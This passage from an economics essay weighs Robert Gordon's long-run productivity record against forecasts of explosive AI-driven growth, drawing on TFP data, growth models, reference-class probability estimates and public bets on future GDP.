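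Sceptics have also suggested that the AI boom raised growth through spending on AI rather than use of it. The Decoder, a technology news site, made this criticism of Brynjolfsson and noted that he co-founded a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI. McAfee and Rock also co-founded the firm, Workhelix, as McAfee discloses. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from *The Economist* in March 2026, cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025.

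That figure covers only six months, and productivity had been growing faster since mid-2022, so it doesn't show that the spending explains almost all of the speedup. It also concerns total output. The spending raises output per hour by less, because building a data centre takes extra hours of work. And without the boom, some of the money and workers would have gone into other projects.

AI may therefore have contributed something since about 2024, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it caused the acceleration. Executives also seem to expect most of the benefits in the future. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that about 95 percent of the sentences in which they linked AI with productivity on earnings calls were about future gains.

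### Faster labour productivity without a surge in TFP

Gordon bet on labour productivity, but his main measure of innovation is TFP, which leaves out the effect of giving workers more equipment. Suppose TFP grows by 0.6 percent a year, about its average since 1970 in Gordon's book, and capital per hour grows by 3.6 percent. With capital's share at one-third, the growth in capital per hour adds 1.2 points, so labour productivity grows by 1.8 percent. That is enough to reach the threshold of the bet without any improvement in TFP growth.

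Labour productivity growth rose from 1.5 percent a year in 2007–19 to 2.1 percent in 2019–24, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs*. TFP growth rose from 0.6 to 0.9 percent, accounting for about half of the acceleration. The other half came from more capital per hour and a more skilled mix of workers. TFP had grown by 1.3 percent a year in 2000–07, during the computer boom and its aftermath.

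The annual figures in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector: Total Factor Productivity* and its companion series on labour productivity show how the mix has changed. They date from March 2026, before the September revisions.

| Year | Labour productivity, % | TFP, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.0 | 3.9 | −1.9 |
| 2022 | −1.6 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| 2023 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
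| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The difference between labour productivity growth and TFP growth is the contribution of capital and of changes in the workforce. That contribution made up less than a third of labour productivity growth in 2023 and almost two-thirds in 2025. TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, while firms were spending more on AI.

The 2021 figure shows why economists often adjust TFP further. When a restaurant closes for a lockdown, its kitchen still counts as capital. When customers return, output jumps without any new equipment or invention, and the increase appears as TFP growth. Economists at the San Francisco Fed therefore estimate how intensively firms are using their workers and machines and subtract the effect. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, explains that people who work harder for a while produce more but have not become more efficient.

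The St. Louis Fed reports that this adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) found no strong evidence of a lasting shift to faster growth over the longer period since 2022. Labour productivity had risen, but the gains in the San Francisco Fed data reflected "better tools for workers" and not yet the wider improvement that TFP is meant to measure.

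On this evidence Gordon can lose the bet and still maintain that innovation has not accelerated, but that claim depends heavily on the adjustment. Syverson notes that the patterns he finds in labour productivity also hold for TFP, and the unadjusted official figures give him some support, since they show TFP growing somewhat faster than in 2007–19. The near-zero figure also covers just one year, during which labour productivity grew by 2.9 percent on the first official estimate. For extra capital alone to explain the gap between the two figures, capital per hour would have had to grow by more than 8 percent, which is hard to believe. Much of the gap must come from the estimate of how hard firms were working their staff and machines, which no one can observe directly.

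TFP could also understate AI's contribution, because growth accounting attributes much of the growth from AI servers to capital and because of the J-curve. Neither point is evidence that the hidden gains are large, but weak TFP growth during an investment boom is poor evidence that AI is a minor technology.

Abdelrahman and Foerster find grounds for "cautious optimism" in the early 1990s, when the two measures also gave mixed signals before productivity growth rose for about a decade. A single precedent is weak evidence about the odds, and this one is less damaging to Gordon than it may seem. His book already includes the boom of 1994–2004, when output per hour grew about as fast as it does now before slowing again. Another such boom would show that he was wrong to leave that decade out of his forecast, but growth would still be well short of the pace of 1920–70.

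## Gordon's history against forecasts of explosive growth, 2021 to 2026

Even a return to the growth of 1920–70 would fall far short of what some AI forecasters expect. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defined "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate, and put its probability by 2100 above 10 percent. He reached this figure by multiplying a better than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a better than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none of them decisive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that they gave even odds of explosive growth by the end of the century.

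Others expect fast growth much sooner. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. Over ten years, growth of 1.8 percent a year, the threshold in Gordon's bet, multiplies output by 1.2. Growth of 10 percent a year multiplies it by 2.6, and growth of 30 percent by 13.8.

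### How AI could make growth explode

Davidson starts from a theory of why growth sped up before 1900. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Ideas matter here because any number of people can use the same one at once. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can copy every factory and double its output, and if the extra people also invent things, output more than doubles.

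A simplified version of the model shows why this matters. Suppose output equals K^α, where K stands for everything that output can buy more of, and people invest a share s of output in more K. Ignoring wear and tear:

growth rate of K = s × K^(α − 1)

Growth slows as K gets larger if α is below 1, stays steady if α is exactly 1, and keeps accelerating if α is above 1. In a modern economy, more output leads to more machines but not more people, because since about 1880 richer families have had fewer children. With K limited to machines, α is roughly capital's share of income, about one-third. Davidson argues that AI able to do human work would restore the old loop, because firms could spend their output on more AI workers, which would produce more output and more ideas.

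Erdil and Besiroglu found that even when ideas get harder to find, growth accelerates if machines and AI workers together contribute more than 0.68 to α, with ideas contributing the other 0.32. An earlier version of their review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), concluded that growth models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the economy could meet that condition, and how fast.

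### The argument from electricity and computers

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy made the historical case against explosive growth. He said electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed material life without visibly changing American growth, which stayed near 2 percent per person for over a century. Clancy thought explosive growth had a 10 to 20 percent chance even if AI could do most or all human tasks, while Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent.

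Clancy does not name Gordon, but Gordon's figures support him. In the fastest half-century they cover, output per hour grew 2.82 percent a year, less than a third of the low end of Amodei's range. Rinehart (2024) also argues from history without naming Gordon. In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, he points out that electric power took about fifty years to replace steam, and that hand-operated telephone switchboards took nearly a century to disappear.

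PBS's *Are the Best Days of the U.S. Economy Over?* reports that when Brynjolfsson argued that people underestimate exponential progress, Gordon answered that computers had been "riding this exponential wave for the last 50 years" without a matching rise in productivity. Harford (2025) writes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that an economist in the late 1960s could have made a good case that growth was about to double, but American growth slumped instead. Population and education were rising quickly at the time, and engineers were already using computers to design better computers.

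Sam Hammond cites Gordon by name in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay for the American think tank FAI. He expects AI to speed up science dramatically, but thinks the long-run future is "closer to the Robert Gordon world", in which one-time gains eventually run out. He writes that AI cannot cure cancer or automate the service industries twice. He also quotes the economist Thomas Philippon, who found only one break in the trend of US TFP over 130 years, around 1930, and cites Gordon's book to link it to electricity.

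Hammond borrows Gordon's reasoning about level effects more than his numbers, and that reasoning limits how far output can rise, not how fast. A one-time tenfold rise in output from AI would mean annual growth of 2.3 percent if spread over a century, 12 percent over twenty years, and 26 percent over ten. Ruling out a burst of very fast growth therefore requires showing that the one-time gain is small or that it will arrive slowly. Gordon's history is good evidence of slow arrival for technologies that needed new factories, wiring and roads. It is weaker evidence about software that runs on computers people already own, though AI that does physical work will need robots and power stations.

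Davidson, who argues that AI could make growth explode, also cites Gordon's book. He thinks growth will probably slow if such AI does not arrive, and lists the book among his reasons.

### What earlier technologies imply for AI

In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel compared AI with electrification in the 1920s and the digital boom around 2000. From these comparisons, they estimated that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over a decade. Added to the 2010s rate of 1.1 percent, that would be enough for Gordon to lose his bet, but growth would remain far below 10 percent.

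They checked this with a second method, which multiplies four quantities. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with those of Daron Acemoglu, a more sceptical economist.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving on each | 27% | 40% |
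| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The tenfold gap comes almost entirely from the first three rows, which are judgements about AI rather than historical facts. The method is also unlikely to forecast explosive growth. Even if AI affected every task, automating every task was profitable, and AI saved the full cost each time, Aghion and Bunel's labour share would give a TFP gain of 57 percent in ten years, or 4.6 percent a year. The formula counts savings on existing work but omits the loop in which output is spent on more AI workers, who then produce new ideas, so a low result is not evidence against that loop.

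In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey expects even less. He thinks the United States would be lucky if AI matched the computer boom, when output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year. He doesn't mention Gordon. His reason is a "verification tax". Unlike a spreadsheet, AI can be wrong in plausible ways, so an expert has to check its work. He cites a trial in which experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19 percent longer with AI tools.

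Checking AI's work takes real effort in law or medicine, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. But the trial tested tools from early 2025, and AI has improved much since then. Checking also takes less effort where a computer can do it, as it now can for many mathematical proofs. Frey gives a good reason to expect uneven gains across occupations, but his evidence is too old to support a ceiling on growth.

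### Turning the record into a probability

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how unlikely Gordon's history makes explosive growth. Under the rule, if something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The calculations here illustrate the reasoning and are not forecasts.

None of the roughly fifteen decades since 1870 had explosive growth, so the chance for the next decade is 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. If we count technologies instead of decades, the chance for AI is 1 in 5, because none of three earlier general-purpose technologies (electricity, the internal combustion engine and computers) caused explosive growth.

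Both numbers use the same history. The second is higher mainly because the rule starts from even odds, and three failures lower the estimate only a little. Even the fifteen decades are weak evidence about a long period. Based on them, the rule gives a one-in-three chance of at least one explosive decade in the eight from 2020 to 2100, well above Davidson's 10 percent.

The starting date also matters. Gordon's record begins in 1870, after the Industrial Revolution had raised growth, so it leaves out the best-known case of a technology doing so. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a list of sixteen general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet. If we count a large, lasting rise in the growth rate as a success, and credit one to farming and one to steam, then two of the sixteen succeeded.

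| Reference class | What counts as a success | Record | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades since 1870 | Growth of 30% a year | 0 of 15 | 1 in 17 |
| Three technologies since 1870 | Growth of 30% a year | 0 of 3 | 1 in 5 |
| The same three and steam | A large, lasting acceleration | 1 of 4 | 1 in 3 |
| Sixteen technologies since farming began | A large, lasting acceleration | 2 of 16 | 1 in 6 |

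The last two rows set an easier test than the first two, because a lasting acceleration counts even if growth stays far below 30 percent a year. By Davidson's figures, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. He is right that anyone who ruled out growth beyond the range observed up to then would have been wrong repeatedly. That history is a precedent for much faster growth, but the latest tenfold increase took five centuries, so it is not a precedent for reaching such growth within a decade or two.

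The latest increase came faster than the one before, which took about 6,400 years, but this pattern did not continue. If the interval had shrunk by the same proportion again, growth would have reached 30 percent around 1940. Davidson attributes the break in the pattern to falling birth rates, which ended the link between output and population. That is plausible, but the ancient figures are very uncertain, and he notes that most research on long-run growth describes a single transition around the Industrial Revolution instead of a steady acceleration.

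Clancy returned to the subject in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), which describes a 2022 tournament where the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, began at 5 percent and fell to 2.5 percent after they exchanged arguments with AI experts. The experts' median stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and their views did not converge. Clancy concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with.

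### Whether AI that does research is a different case

Besiroglu's main reply to Clancy was that electricity, chemistry and computers are the wrong reference class for AI, because none of them could fully replace human labour and so none changed how an economy acquires workers and researchers. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest treating AI as the next phase of a process of automation that includes steam, electricity and semiconductors. They say an advantage of this view is that it lets economists learn from history, which makes the assumption useful but isn't evidence that it is true.

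Baily and colleagues distinguish three kinds of invention by their effect on growth. A light bulb has only a level effect, so growth slows again once everyone has one. The electric dynamo, a general-purpose technology, kept growth higher for longer. The microscope made research more productive. Baily and colleagues call such tools "inventions of methods of invention" and think they can raise growth for as long as people use them to discover more.

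A forecast in a collection by Cunningham (2025) gives figures for both a temporary and a lasting boost to growth. In the forecast, AI makes workers who do 60 percent of the economy's work 30 percent more productive. This raises output by 18 percent over ten years, or about 1.7 percent a year, after which the boost ends. Faster innovation adds one percentage point a year indefinitely. The lasting boost matters more in the long run, but the two together are still far from 10 percent growth.

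Baily, Byrne and colleagues find suggestive evidence in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026) that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. Scientists and programmers account for a larger share of its use than of the workforce, and more companies mention AI in connection with research. They also warn that the benefits of earlier machine learning may be fading, in which case generative AI would have to replace them just to keep productivity growth at its current rate.

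AI's use as a research tool does not take it out of Gordon's reference class, though, because the scientific tools that Mokyr emphasised did not bring back fast growth after 1970. Productivity growth also lagged between 1980 and 2020 even though the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. The reply works only if AI replaces researchers in nearly all of their tasks.

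Clancy explained why with a simplified version of the model by Aghion and his co-authors. Suppose an invention requires many tasks, all of them necessary. Machines do some of them instantly, and the researchers they displace move to the rest. Then:

speed of research = 1 ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)

Automating half the tasks doubles the speed of research. Automating 80 percent makes it five times faster, enough to turn 2 percent growth into 10 percent if growth kept pace with research, and automating 90 percent makes it ten times faster. If inventions also get harder to make, a steady rise in automation may only keep growth constant, which is how Clancy explains the twentieth century. Besiroglu answered that enough machines can partly make up for missing human work, and that companies can add computing power far faster than a country can add people. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth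 redux* describes such a model, in which growth passes 30 percent when AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

AI's recent work in mathematics is the clearest sign that it can do research and not just assist with it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. Earlier research tools such as microscopes and gene sequencers could not write proofs, so Besiroglu's distinction is no longer hypothetical. But unlike mathematics, most industrial research needs laboratories, clinical trials or prototypes.

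AI research is closer to the feedback loop in the growth models. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic did not allow much of the most informative evidence to be published, so outsiders cannot check the estimate in detail. Clancy's model predicts a doubling from automating half the tasks. METR's estimate is strong evidence that AI speeds up the making of better AI, but only indirect evidence about medicine, energy or construction, where most of the economy's bottlenecks are.

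Jones and Tonetti modelled the whole economy, using decades of US data and allowing AI to automate both production and research. They found that growth accelerates, but "remarkably" slowly, because the tasks that improve least hold back the rest. Coey objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, and that relationships estimated from the past forty years may not hold under AI. This is the reference-class problem again, because the model's data come from a period in which people did the research.

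### Fast progress in AI with slower growth in output

Ben Moll and Alex Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they accept that standard growth theory allows output to double every year. They still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They point out that growth of 4.7 percent a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, while 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich.

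They argue that double-digit growth requires five things to all happen. Firms must automate quickly across the whole economy, people must keep spending heavily on what AI produces, and there must be enough buyers and investment. AI must not cause very costly cyberattacks, and it must make technology advance explosively by automating research. The last requirement seems too strict, because Davidson found that some models produce explosive growth from replacing workers alone, with no change in how research works. Slow adoption and shifts in spending are more serious obstacles.

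GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth of different products, weighted by how much people spend on them. If AI made half of the economy grow by 30 percent a year while the other half grew by 2 percent, total growth would at first be 16 percent. But the automated products would get cheaper, and people can use only a limited amount of them. If their share of spending fell to a tenth, total growth would drop to 4.8 percent, even with AI advancing as fast as before. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives the real example of software, which accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so even making all of it free would not transform total output.

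This argument explains how computers could improve so much with so little effect on growth, and it could apply to AI even if AI resembles computers in no other way. But it depends on people still doing some expensive work. If robots could also build houses and care for the sick, there would be less of that work for spending to shift toward. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, by which time robots may be able to do both.

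Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent output growth is also well above Gordon's forecast. Because the American population is growing slowly, most of that growth would have to come from higher output per person, which Gordon expected to rise by 0.8 percent a year. Output per person would then grow faster than in any period in his table.

Moll has bet on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms, which were agreed in August. He and Andrew Ho lose if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, counting only peaks at least a year old. That condition prevents a rebound from a recession from deciding the bet. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Ho staked $200,000 against $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At these four-to-one odds, Moll and Ho come out ahead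 on average if the chance of such growth is below 20 percent.

The threshold is at the top of Amodei's range, so Moll would win even if output per person grew by 10 percent every year until 2033. The deadline is also early compared with the older forecasts. Davidson wrote in 2021 that economic trends were evidence against explosive growth within twenty years. If growth settles at 4 or 5 percent, MacAskill will lose to Moll, and Gordon will lose to Brynjolfsson by a wide margin.
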